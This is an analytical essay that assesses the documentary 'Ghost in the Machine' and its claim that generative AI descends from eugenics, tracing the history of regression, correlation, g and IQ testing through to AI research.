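# The argument of Valerie Veatch's documentary "Ghost in the Machine" that generative AI descends from eugenics

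## What the film argues

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2026 documentary directed by Valerie Veatch, argues that generative AI descends from eugenics and still carries its assumptions (the lineage thesis). Eugenics is the programme of improving a human population by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883. In the twentieth century its supporters won forced-sterilisation laws in many American states, and the Nazis took up its ideas.

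The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 26 January 2026, and the American public broadcaster PBS showed it on 14 September in its documentary series Independent Lens. ITVS, the series' producer, describes it as an eight-chapter inquiry in *“Ghost in the Machine,” a Gripping and Urgently Relevant Investigative Documentary* (2026). The film covers eugenics and the founding of Silicon Valley early on. Its later subjects include labour, environmental damage and the concentration of power, according to Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026). The title comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the phrase in 1949 to mock the idea of a mind separate from the body. The Sundance reviews describe the 110-minute festival version, while the broadcast version, PBS's *Ghost in the Machine*, runs just under 97 minutes.

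Machine learning means fitting a mathematical model to data so that it can predict or generate something. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect messages that people have marked as spam or not, and a procedure adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its predictions mostly match those marks. Generative AI applies machine learning to very large collections of text, images or video to produce new ones. Race science, also called scientific racism, is research that claims to rank human races by inborn traits such as intelligence. It overlapped heavily with eugenics, and many people did both, but a eugenicist could target the poor of his own race, and a race scientist could rank races without proposing selective breeding.

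### How Veatch made the film

Veatch began work on the film in January 2025, after testing OpenAI's video generator Sora and recoiling from the racial and sexual stereotypes in its output, according to The Utah Review's *A robust intellectually curious inquiry into the Not AI motif* (2026). She had not planned to make a film about eugenics. She read technical papers and wrote to researchers cited in the footnotes. Dan McQuillan, a computing academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, and the author of *Resisting AI*, was the first to give her an interview. Veatch told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that McQuillan said the technology had its roots in eugenics. She was unconvinced until she had looked into it.

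The rest of the production was cheap and quick. Veatch funded it herself, with a little grant money for archive footage, and assembled the film from video calls, according to anlen and Cizek's *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*. The credits in Independent Lens' *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) list 38 speakers, mostly academics and writers but also several Kenyan data workers. In Filmmaker Magazine's *We Will Be Passing Out Little NOT AI Buttons to Our Audiences*, Veatch explained that she asked speakers to sign releases only after they had watched the finished film and seen how she used their ideas. This gave them more protection against misquotation than most documentary makers offer.

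Veatch found her forty interviewees through each other's citations, and was struck that they all told pieces of the same story. People who cite one another tend to agree, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from forty independent sources.

Veatch deliberately left out the heads of AI companies. She told Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The gen AI Kool-Aid tastes like eugenics*, that they already speak enough to the press and that getting access to them would have required compromises. She also told Filmmaker Magazine that she would not trust a story that featured their voices. This choice is defensible for an essay film, but it means the audience hears grave charges about what these men believe without hearing any of them respond.

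### Four links

The film's argument that generative AI descends from eugenics combines four claims, about methods, an idea, people and beliefs. Any of them could be true while the others are false. Reviewers seldom say which speaker makes which claim. Apart from one attributed remark, the best guide to who makes each one is what the speakers have published and their place in the credits, which list them in order of appearance.

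Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed statistical tools while they studied heredity and racial difference, and machine learning grew out of those tools. Adams (2026), in *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, reports the education scholar Ezekiel Dixon-Román explaining on screen that many of the models of Pearson and other statisticians "emerged specifically out of eugenics". The mathematician Aubrey Clayton, who wrote *Bernoulli's Fallacy* (2021), a critical history of statistics, appears shortly before him. Linking Pearson to chatbots also requires the premise that machine learning is applied statistics, which the linguist Emily M. Bender, another of the film's speakers, asserts in the newsletter *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026).

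In its strongest form, the link concerns what the tools do as well as why their inventors made them. Eugenicists needed to measure people, compare each person with an average and rank the results, and they made tools for this. A model that learns from data what is typical and then treats people accordingly serves the same purpose. *The Masculinist and Eugenicist Origins of AI Are Writ Large* (2026), an admiring review in Ms. Magazine, goes further and claims that eugenics itself relied on the same kinds of algorithms that lie behind much of machine learning. That is the reviewer's interpretation, and it goes well beyond the remark that Adams reports.

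**The idea of intelligence.** Next Best Picture's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives the fullest outline of this link. The chain starts with Galton's wish to breed a superior race. Next comes the psychologist Charles Spearman, who inferred a single underlying mental ability, general intelligence or g, from the correlations between people's scores on different tests. The chain ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at or above human level, which the film presents as the direct descendant of g. Angela Saini, whose book *Superior* (2019) is a history of race science, is the person most likely to present this part of the argument; she comes just before Clayton in the credits.

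Veatch connects g to AGI by more than the shared word "general". She argues that people who wanted to rank minds had to treat intelligence as a set of traits that an examiner could observe and score. In an interview with Stiff (2026), *Valerie Veatch on Ghost in the Machine and Doing the Cringe*, she called the result a checklist, which engineers can then fit a computer to. She told The Utah Review that machines had not learned to think, but that people had come to picture thinking as something more measurable and so more like what a computer does. On this view, superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human mind, makes sense only to someone who already accepts that minds lie along one scale. Next Best Picture adds that Spearman designed g explicitly to reinforce white superiority and that American sterilisation laws rested on it, but the checklist argument would keep some of its force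 even if those historical claims were false.

The film's account of Silicon Valley's founders centres on William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, brought the silicon business to the valley and later proposed on television to pay people to be sterilised. He taught at Stanford, which Cockerell (2026), in *A hotbed of eugenics*, describes as a former hub of scientific racism. The historian Becca Lewis and the science writer Adam Becker, who are listed close together in the credits, probably present this part of the argument. At the question session after the premiere, Becker said that the ethos of Silicon Valley's billionaires had never really been on the left, so their recent turn towards Donald Trump should surprise nobody.

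Reviewers interpret this link differently. Creative Good's writer speaks of the "centrality" of the eugenics movement in the founding of Silicon Valley. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* is just as sympathetic to the film but says only that Shockley's thinking *could have* influenced John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". That is a much weaker claim, because McCarthy would have to be the link between Shockley's Silicon Valley and AI as a field.

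The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs that, in their view, drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Veatch found their paper early in her research. In the film, she connects Silicon Valley's leaders with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. Film Threat's article *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) names Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as men who have embraced Bostrom's ideas.

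With this last link, Veatch moves from recounting history to accusing AI companies. Pulliam-Moore makes clear that she does not dispute the usual account, which is that models produce racist material because they learned from it. She uses the history to explain why the companies seem so uninterested in fixing the problem. That explanation works only if executives hold unpleasant theories of human worth and those theories affect what their companies build, test and leave alone.

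### Reception

Reviews were mostly good. In an early tally, 79% of 14 critics were positive, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Ghost in the Machine (2026 film)*. The warmest praise came from TheWrap's critic, who wrote in *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) that only the most self-serving AI evangelists would deny the film's rigour. The film's website, *Ghost in the Machine* (Veatch, 2026), quotes a four-star review from *The Guardian* that calls the film a useful primer on AI history.

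Critics complained more often about the film's craft than about its history. In Review Online's critic (2026) thought the sloppy execution undermined some valuable historiography. Several critics, including TheWrap's, disliked Veatch's use of AI-generated images in a film that urges people to refuse AI; she told Stiff that she had since removed many of them. InSession Film's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times* (2026) gave the film a D+ for being overloaded and out of date. Muldowney and Bender replied that historical context does not expire, which is true but does not really address the criticism, since InSession Film's critic had praised the research and complained about old news and stale memes.

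Two reviewers objected to the argument. Engadget's noted that the film leaves no room for any benefit from AI, so supporters of the technology could dismiss it as a hit job. POV Magazine's *Ghost in the Machine Review* (2026), though mostly admiring, complained that Veatch repeats some of the more tenuous claims several times "without even the semblance of counterargument". Hardly anyone, even among those who disliked the film, checked the eugenics chapters against the historical record. Next Best Picture gave the film five out of ten but still called the eugenics connection its most compelling part. The good reviews are therefore evidence that the argument is persuasive, but very little evidence that it is right.

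### Three positions

McQuillan fully accepts the claim that generative AI descends from eugenics. "The link to eugenics is not metaphorical," he says in Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary*. He sees in both an impulse to turn messy human life into data, rank and sort it, and pass off unequal treatment as scientific necessity. Eugenicists spoke of heredity, while AI companies speak of optimisation and risk scores. He concludes that regulation will not rescue the technology, and he calls the hope of keeping AI while removing its harms one of the "comforting narratives" that help the industry absorb its critics. Black Agenda Report's *Exorcising AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and treats the film as having settled the dispute.

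McQuillan's description fits software that scores benefit claimants or ranks suspects for the police much better than it fits a model that writes an email or draws a picture, which does not obviously rank anybody. The lineage thesis is about generative AI, so someone who accepts everything McQuillan says about risk scores still needs a further argument to reach the same conclusion about ChatGPT.

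Veatch usually agrees with McQuillan. She told anlen and Cizek that AI and white supremacy are stories that "you can't separate". But in the interview with Stiff she also said that computing often reflects and intensifies what is happening in the society around it, and that people should reorganise society before they release more of the technology. That leaves open, at least in principle, the possibility of a decent society with decent algorithms. McQuillan may leave it open too, since his complaint is about AI "as it is being built and deployed".

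Others accept much of the history and take it as a warning. POV Magazine's critic writes that sinister beginnings do not "inherently doom the result", and regards it as an open question whether people can turn techniques with such a past to good ends. PBS, the film's broadcaster, takes a similar position. In its blurb for *AI shares roots with eugenics*, it accepts the shared origin but asks whether AI can still help to create a more equitable future, which is close to the hope that McQuillan calls a comforting narrative. The scholar Anita Say Chan's book *Predatory Data* (2025) offers some support for this position. Chan argues that eugenicist data practices shape the present, but according to New Books Network's *Predatory Data*, she devotes half the book to community projects that put data to other uses, beginning with the charts and maps of Hull House, a settlement house for immigrants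 in Chicago. If reformers were using data against the hierarchies of their day while eugenicists were using it to defend them, then eugenics was not the only tradition of data use that later generations could inherit.

A third answer, which hardly appears in the film's reviews, is that the origin is irrelevant to what AI is now. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, which engineers arrive at by reducing the model's errors on its training data. Nobody's opinion about heredity enters the calculation, and a formula gives the same result whoever wrote it down first. If a video generator whitens a Black woman's skin, the causes are in the data and in what the company chose to test and correct. Someone who accepts this argument can still think the company behaved disgracefully, but would see no need to bring up Galton when criticizing it.

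### When an origin matters

The third answer relies on a charge of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its origin alone. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is a poor source for a chemical theory, but that is no reason to reject this one, which chemists accept because of how benzene behaves in experiments. Similarly, Pearson's racism is not by itself a reason to think that a correlation is wrong or that a program that computes correlations is racist.

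The reply is that a thing's origin matters when its original purpose survives in its design or use. Southern states in the United States wrote literacy tests for voters to keep Black citizens from voting. If a county had kept using such a test after the people who wrote it had died, it would still have turned away the people they meant to exclude, even if the clerk in charge meant no harm. Mentioning the test's purpose is not a fallacy, because that purpose explains the test's design and helps an investigator know what to look for. To condemn the test, though, someone has to show that it still excludes people.

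Much depends on what "rooted in eugenics" means, and people in this debate use the phrase in at least three senses. One is historical, that eugenicists invented a method, shaped an idea or built an institution from which AI later grew. Dated papers, letters and career records can establish this. It also matters whether the same method was already available from people with no interest in eugenics, because the eugenic origin explains little if AI could easily have developed without it.

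Descent can also mean that part of present-day AI still rests on an assumption eugenicists held, for example that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Evidence for this has to come from the systems themselves, not from biography. It has to show which assumption survives, where it sits in the training data, the training objective or the tests companies use to measure progress, and what would change if engineers removed it.

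The last claim is that the people who run AI companies hold beliefs akin to those of the eugenicists. Evidence for this has to come from their own words, funding and decisions. A loose resemblance is not enough, because many people admire intelligence without wanting to decide who has children. To support Veatch's argument, the beliefs must also explain conduct that has no simpler explanation. Veatch says that when she complained about Sora's biases, OpenAI staff thanked her for the reminder and said they were launching a product. The pressure of a deadline could explain that response without any eugenicist belief.

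## Whether the statistics behind machine learning carry eugenic assumptions

The film's claim about methods is the easiest of its four to check, because Galton, Pearson and their successors published their work in dated papers. The claim holds only if eugenics shaped the mathematics itself, rather than just motivating its inventors, and if generative models use that mathematics.

### Peas, heights and forearms

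In 1875 Galton gave friends packets of sweet pea seeds, sorted by size, and they grew the plants and sent back the next generation. Large seeds produced large offspring, but the offspring were closer to the average than their parents. Galton later found the same pattern in people. Mao (2026) recounts in *How statistical is eugenics?* that Galton tabulated the heights of more than 900 parent-child pairs, using the average height of the two parents. Parents three inches above the average had children about two inches above it. Galton called this regression, and it troubled him because it suggested that breeding only from the most successful people would achieve less than he hoped.

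Regression now means any method for predicting one quantity from others by fitting a line or curve to data. For a straight line the formula is:

slope = sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) ÷ sum of (x − mean of x)²

In Galton's case, x is the parents' height and y is the child's. Each product in the numerator is positive when the parents and child are both above or both below their averages, and negative when one is above and the other below. Dividing the sum of these products by the spread of x gives the average difference in children's height for each inch of difference in parents' height, which Galton found to be about two-thirds of an inch.

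In 1888 Galton compared men's heights with the length of their forearms. Forearms vary by fewer inches than heights do, so the slope depended on which measurement he used to predict the other. When he expressed each measurement in units of its own spread, the two slopes became the same number, about 0.8. That number is the correlation, and Pearson gave it its standard formula in 1896:

correlation = the same sum of products ÷ √[sum of (x − mean of x)² × sum of (y − mean of y)²]

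It always lies between -1 and 1, and it treats x and y alike.

Pearson added two other tools that people still use every day. His chi-squared test (1900) compares observed counts with the counts a theory predicts. It squares the difference for each category, divides that by the predicted count, and then adds up the results across categories. Pearson then worked out how often chance alone would produce a total at least that large, a probability now called the p-value. Principal components (1901) compress many measurements into a few by finding the line, or plane, that passes closest to a cloud of points.

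In 1936 Ronald Fisher, who held the chair of eugenics that Galton had endowed at University College London, published discriminant analysis in the *Annals of Eugenics*. The method finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best separates known groups. Fisher used three species of iris as his example, but his colleague Mildred Barnard had applied the idea to Egyptian skulls the year before.

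### What they wanted the tools for

Nobody seriously disputes that Galton wanted to understand human inheritance in order to improve the human stock. Pearson's purpose is less clear. Magnello, in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, argues that Pearson's statistics grew out of problems that the zoologist Raphael Weldon brought him while looking for natural selection in animals such as crabs. She points out that Pearson ran his biometric and eugenics laboratories separately, with different methods, and took on the eugenics laboratory reluctantly, as a favour to Galton.

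Pearson gave a different account. In a 1912 lecture quoted in the course slides *Week 04 Statistics and eugenics*, he said that showing how Darwinism applied to human problems had for many years been the "raison d'etre of my statistical work". He also did not need Galton or Weldon to make him a eugenicist. Forster's *Karl Pearson and the History of Eugenics at UCL* quotes a book of 1888, three years before Pearson met Weldon, in which he already wanted the state to intervene against "anti-social propagators of inefficient and unnecessary human beings". It seems most likely that many of his statistical problems came from research on crabs, while human evolution was a large part of why he cared about the answers.

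The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the best-known case that these motives affected the mathematics. In *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925* (1978), he argued that eugenics helped statistics grow as an institution and that conflicting social interests lay behind its scientific quarrels. He went further in a later book, claiming that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". Edwards, a geneticist and former student of Fisher's, replied in *Hereditary Genius*, his review of the book, that the social theory is unnecessary because "where it is successful it is obvious". He also noted that MacKenzie had conceded that eugenics generally did not explain what was new in Fisher's statistics.

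MacKenzie saw British eugenics as serving class interests at least as much as racial ones. In his account it was a creed of the professional middle class, who owed their position to examinations and expertise and found it natural to rank everyone else by ability, with paupers at the bottom. Good evidence supports this view. Forster describes an 1881 essay in which Pearson called the proletariat "dumb helpless masses" and feared a revolution. Fisher proposed family allowances proportional to earnings, so that lawyers and doctors would have more children, and according to Mao he despised the idle aristocracy more than the poor. Both men also held openly racist views, and Pearson praised war against "inferior races". Still, Veatch treats eugenics and white supremacy as one thing, which fits Britain less well than it fits the United States.

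### The quarrel over a table with four cells

MacKenzie's best example is a dispute between Pearson and his former student George Udny Yule over how to measure the association between two yes-or-no traits. Suppose that a teacher has classed both children in 200 pairs of siblings as bright or dull:

| | Second child bright | Second child dull |
|---|---|---|
| **First child bright** | 60 | 40 |
| **First child dull** | 40 | 60 |

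Yule's coefficient, Q, takes the product of the two cells where the children match, subtracts the product of the two where they differ, and divides the result by the sum of the two products. That gives (3,600 − 1,600) ÷ (3,600 + 1,600), or 0.385. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation with "bright" coded as 1 and "dull" as 0. Here it is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2.

Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient assumes that brightness is a continuous quantity that follows a bell curve, and that the teacher merely draws a line across it. The statistician then looks for the correlation between the two hidden quantities that would put 30% of pairs in the top left cell. Both lines here fall exactly in the middle, so the correlation is the sine of 18 degrees, or 0.309.

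Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, admitted that no single measure was right. He showed that three simple measures ranked three smallpox epidemics in three different orders. He liked Q because it does not change when the authorities vaccinate more people but the death rates among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated stay the same. He wrote that the people who had died of smallpox "are all equally dead", and he objected to assuming that a hidden bell curve lay behind such categories.

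Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in 1913 with nearly 200 angry pages. They argued that death and recovery were a crude measure of the severity of the attack, which was continuous. On the London figures that Pearson had used, phi is 0.29, the tetrachoric coefficient is about 0.6 and Q is 0.80, so a reader could get very different impressions of the same epidemic depending on the coefficient.

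Pearson's assumption suited his studies of heredity well. He could calculate an ordinary correlation for the heights of brothers and sisters, but nobody could measure their conscientiousness directly. The tetrachoric coefficient converted teachers' classifications into a number on the same scale as the one for height. In 1904 he used it on about 4,000 pairs of siblings and found roughly the same correlation, around 0.5, for temperament and ability as for physical traits. He concluded that people inherit both in the same way and that no amount of education can create intelligence: "You must breed it". He could not have compared the two sets of results this way using Q or phi.

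Pearson's conclusion does not follow, because siblings share a home as well as parents, and two correlations can be equal for different reasons. The coefficient only made the comparison possible, and Pearson himself decided that similar numbers meant a common cause.

Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, doubts that the quarrel mattered much. He proved that for any given row and column totals, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one value of the tetrachoric coefficient, and that when one is zero, so is the other. Either both show an association or neither does, so a doctor has good reason not to worry about which to use. But the choice matters for Pearson's argument, which depended on the size of the coefficient. If the siblings in the table had a correlation of 0.31 for height, the tetrachoric coefficient would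 make brightness look just as heritable as height, while phi would make it look about a third less heritable.

MacKenzie's argument therefore still holds, at least for the tetrachoric coefficient. But machine learning engineers did not adopt that coefficient, which is used mainly in psychology. They often score yes-or-no classifiers with phi, which they call the Matthews correlation coefficient.

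### Bad studies and bad habits

Pearson's worst applied work appeared in 1925, in the first volume of *Annals of Eugenics*, which he founded and edited. He and Margaret Moul asked whether Britain should admit Jewish immigrants from Russia and Poland. *Karl Pearson and Eugenics* (Delzell and Poliak, 2012) re-examines the study. From 1910, the researchers had examined children at one school, the Jews' Free School in East London. They recorded the children's health and cleanliness and their parents' literacy, and had teachers rate the children's intelligence on a scale Pearson had designed. Delzell and Poliak mention 600 children, but the tables they reproduce contain 607 boys and 559 girls. Pearson and Moul concluded that the Jewish population was "somewhat inferior physically and mentally" to the native one.

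They had examined no other children. They took the figures for non-Jewish pupils from other researchers, often without sample sizes and sometimes from five to ten years earlier. Many pupils were recent immigrants, and their teachers' ratings were not comparable with those of teachers elsewhere. The headmaster who gave permission later said that he had not known the study was about immigration.

The statistics were also flawed. When the full table of intelligence grades showed no significant link with parents' literacy, Pearson and Moul merged the grades into two categories and computed tetrachoric correlations. Delzell and Poliak could not reproduce the correlation for girls, and their chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.21, which is no evidence of a link. Pearson and Moul also dismissed tuberculosis figures that favoured Jews, partly because the figures came from a single London borough,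 even though they relied on a single London school themselves.

In 1927 Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes tested Jewish and non-Jewish children from similar backgrounds in the same schools, and the Jewish children did better on many of the measures. They refuted Pearson with better sampling and did not need a different kind of mathematics.

Clayton thinks eugenics damaged statistical methods as well as producing bad studies. In *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he argues that significance testing still has traces of its first use. In a significance test, researchers assume there is no difference, calculate a p-value and usually call the result significant if that value is below 5%. One of Pearson's early problems was whether a lopsided distribution of old German skulls meant that the graves held two races. Clayton says eugenicists needed only to show that a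 difference existed, not how large it was or what caused it. Researchers still make this mistake. In 1968 the psychologists David Lykken and Paul Meehl found that all 105 pairings of answers they examined from 57,000 Minnesota school pupils were statistically significant, including the link between birth order and religious views.

Clayton is right about the mistake but less convincing about where it came from. In 1710, John Arbuthnot tested whether chance could explain the surplus of boys among London births, and in 1908 William Gosset devised one of the most popular tests while working for the Guinness brewery. A yes-or-no answer appeals to anyone who has to approve a drug or accept a batch of barley. In any case, engineers do not use significance testing to train neural networks.

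Clayton (2024) also argues, in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, that machine-learning models are "sophisticated correlation engines", newer versions of what Pearson had in mind. Pearson thought that science should describe and predict, and give up looking for causes. Clayton claims that the eugenicists designed correlation to pass for causation, much as a manufacturer designs a rifle to kill. His own history makes this hard to believe, because Galton seems in it to be correcting an error rather than designing a trick. Clayton explains that Galton first looked for causes of regression in remote ancestors, then gave up that explanation after noticing that very tall children also tend to have parents nearer the average.

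"Correlation engine" is a loose but defensible description of how models learn. It is weak evidence that they descend from eugenics, because long before eugenics, Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from recorded cycles without a physical theory of what caused them. Clayton also wrote that an AI that doesn't understand causality could never solve novel logic puzzles, but today's models routinely solve them.

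### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a curve or threshold. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early network that learned its weights from examples. He based his work on a 1943 model of nerve cells by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

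Training a network requires a measure of error and a way to reduce it. The classic measure is the sum of the squared errors. Adrien-Marie Legendre published a method for minimizing this sum, called least squares, in 1805 for calculating the orbits of comets. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who said he had already used the method for years, gave it a basis in probability in 1809. Least squares produces exactly the slope in the formula above, so astronomers could fit Galton's line more than a decade before he was born.

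Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847, also with astronomy in mind. The method changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats. Backpropagation calculates that direction for every weight in a network with many layers by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986.

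The last major component is the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translating between languages. It breaks text into small units and represents each as a list of numbers. To calculate how much one unit should affect another, it multiplies two such lists together item by item and adds up the products. The top line of Pearson's formula is also a sum of products, but mathematicians multiplied lists of numbers in this way long before anyone did it to study heredity.

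Fisher's work has a stronger link to generative AI than Galton's or Pearson's. In its first stage of training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next unit of text, and engineers adjust the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. This method is called maximum likelihood. Fisher first published it in 1912, when he was an undergraduate already active in Cambridge's eugenics society, and later developed it into a general theory. But the method contains no assumption about heredity or ability, and Edwards mentions that Gauss had earlier used something very close to it for astronomy.

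Galton and Pearson left machine learning a great deal. They introduced the word "regression" and the habit of studying variation between individuals, whereas astronomers had treated variation as error to remove. Engineers use correlation coefficients to compare a model's scores with human ratings, and principal components to simplify data or examine a model's internals. These tools are useful but peripheral to generative AI, and an engineer could train a chatbot without them.

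### Two mistakes in The Verge

In his interview with Veatch for The Verge, Pulliam-Moore writes that Pearson developed logistic regression, and that Galton had shaped Pearson's thinking with his "multidimensional modeling", which Galton used to measure the attractiveness of African and European women.

Pearson did not invent logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. The last step of a language model is a version of this method with many possible outcomes. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the curve between 1838 and 1845 to describe population growth. Joseph Berkson turned it into a method for analysing doses of drugs and poisons in 1944, eight years after Pearson's death, and David Cox gave the method much of its modern form in 1958. The nearest connection with Pearson is his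 former student Raymond Pearl, who rediscovered Verhulst's curve with Lowell Reed in 1920 while forecasting the population of the United States.

The remark about women seems to combine two unpleasant episodes. In southern Africa in the early 1850s, Galton measured a woman's figure from a distance with a sextant and trigonometry. Much later, he walked around British towns secretly pricking holes in paper to record whether the women he passed were attractive, indifferent or repellent, and ranked London highest and Aberdeen lowest. The phrase fits his work on the heights of parents and children much better, because there he did model two variables together.

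Both statements are in the reporter's words, not Veatch's. Dixon-Román's remark in the film that many of these models came out of eugenics is vaguer and easier to defend, so there is no good reason to attribute either mistake to the film.

### Whether statistics has moved on

Many statisticians accept this history but deny that it matters to the methods. A University of Edinburgh lecture for biology students accepts that statistics has eugenic roots but says that the field is now "divorced" from them. Machine Learning Times explains that statistics lost its ties to eugenics as every science adopted statistics and the Nazis discredited eugenics. The blog post *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020) says that without Fisher's racism, the methods "hold up just fine". Mao thinks that teachers should tell students this history, but he also says that the tools are "not contaminated by their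 origins".

These replies are right about the formulas, but they apply less to the practice of measuring people in order to sort them, which did not end with eugenics. In the 1870s Galton tried to find the criminal face by printing portraits of convicts on top of one another. Two well-known face-recognition methods of the 1990s, eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, applied Pearson's principal components and Fisher's discriminant analysis to photographs. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained several programs, including a neural network, on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men and reported that the programs could tell convicted criminals from other people by their faces. Critics noticed that the men without convictions were more likely to wear white collars and to appear to be smiling.

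Wu and Zhang's programs were classifiers, designed to sort people into groups. A generative model can also do this, for instance when an employer asks a chatbot to score a hundred job applicants out of ten. The network runs the same kind of calculation when a cook asks it for a recipe, so the assumption that one number can capture a person's worth comes from the employer.

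## Whether the idea of intelligence and Silicon Valley's founders connect eugenics to AI

Veatch argues that the habit of placing people on a single scale of intelligence came from eugenicists, and that AI companies now apply it to machines. She also links eugenics to AI through the men who built Silicon Valley.

### Eminent men and school marks

Galton had no intelligence test when he wrote *Hereditary Genius* (1869), so he used reputation to measure ability. He listed judges, generals, scientists, poets and other men he considered eminent, a standard he thought about one man in 4,000 met. He then looked up their relatives and counted nearly a thousand eminent men in some 300 families. He knew that a judge's son has advantages besides heredity. He answered that popes had often adopted nephews and given them every help, yet few of the nephews distinguished themselves, though he admitted that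 he had not studied the Italians with any special care. In the same book, in a chapter on the "comparative worth" of races, he ranked Africans about two grades of ability below the English and the ancient Athenians about two grades above the English.

Spearman supplied the mathematics in 1904. Among one group of English pupils, marks in classics correlated with marks in French at 0.83, and with the ability to tell musical notes apart at 0.66. He concluded that each score depends partly on g and partly on something peculiar to the test. If so, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their separate correlations with g. Four tests that correlate with g at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate with each other like this:

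| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test 1** | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| **Test 2** | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| **Test 3** | | | 0.42 |

Spearman found roughly this pattern, with the numbers shrinking along the rows and down the columns, and took it as evidence for g.

In 1916 the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any g. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and the four tests draw at random on 81, 64, 49 and 36 of them. The first two tests will share about 52 abilities, and their correlation will be 52 ÷ √(81 × 64), or 0.72. The other five correlations also match the table.

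Psychologists have confirmed many times that scores on different cognitive tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in a set of these tests. Psychologists still dispute whether one mental capacity causes the correlation or g merely summarises it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that Spearman's kind of analysis can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out the alternatives.

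Spearman had eugenic ambitions. In 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined a minimum score for the vote and "above all for the right to have offspring", and in 1927 he accepted American comparisons that put Black people below white people in g. Next Best Picture's critic understood the film to say that Spearman designed g explicitly to reinforce white superiority. His 1904 paper is poor evidence for that, because it compares English schoolchildren with one another.

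### From Paris to Stanford

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet, working with Théodore Simon, created the first modern intelligence test to find schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. Galton had measured reaction times and hearing, but Binet set 30 short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and defining words (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). He protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a child's intelligence was fixed.

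The German psychologist William Stern then introduced the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Testers found the age at which a child's performance would be typical, divided it by the child's real age, and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers instead set the average score at 100, and a score shows only where someone stands relative to other people.

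Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, published the Stanford-Binet, his American version of the test, in 1916. He did not share Binet's doubts. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, the book that introduced the test, he hoped that testing would help in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". After describing two low-scoring boys, he wrote that their dullness "seems to be racial".

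American eugenicists used the test to argue for sterilisation. When Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old in a state institution, its witnesses cited a Stanford-Binet result that gave her a mental age of nine. The Supreme Court allowed the sterilisation in 1927. But Indiana had passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, before American psychologists started using Binet's test, so Next Best Picture's critic is wrong to say that the laws rested on g. Officials already wanted the policy, and test scores later made it look scientific.

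### The definition in "Sparks"

The best-documented case of this history entering AI is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck on early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. Its first version used a 1994 definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

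The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had drafted that definition for a statement in *The Wall Street Journal*, in response to attacks on Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve*. She sent the statement to 131 researchers, and 52 signed it. It put the average IQ of Black Americans at about 85, against about 100 for white Americans, and attributed differences between individuals more to genes than to environment. It gave no definitive reason for the gap between groups, but the psychologist Donald Campbell, who refused to sign, thought the order of its points suggested a genetic one. At least 20 of the signatories had taken money from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation that paid for race science.

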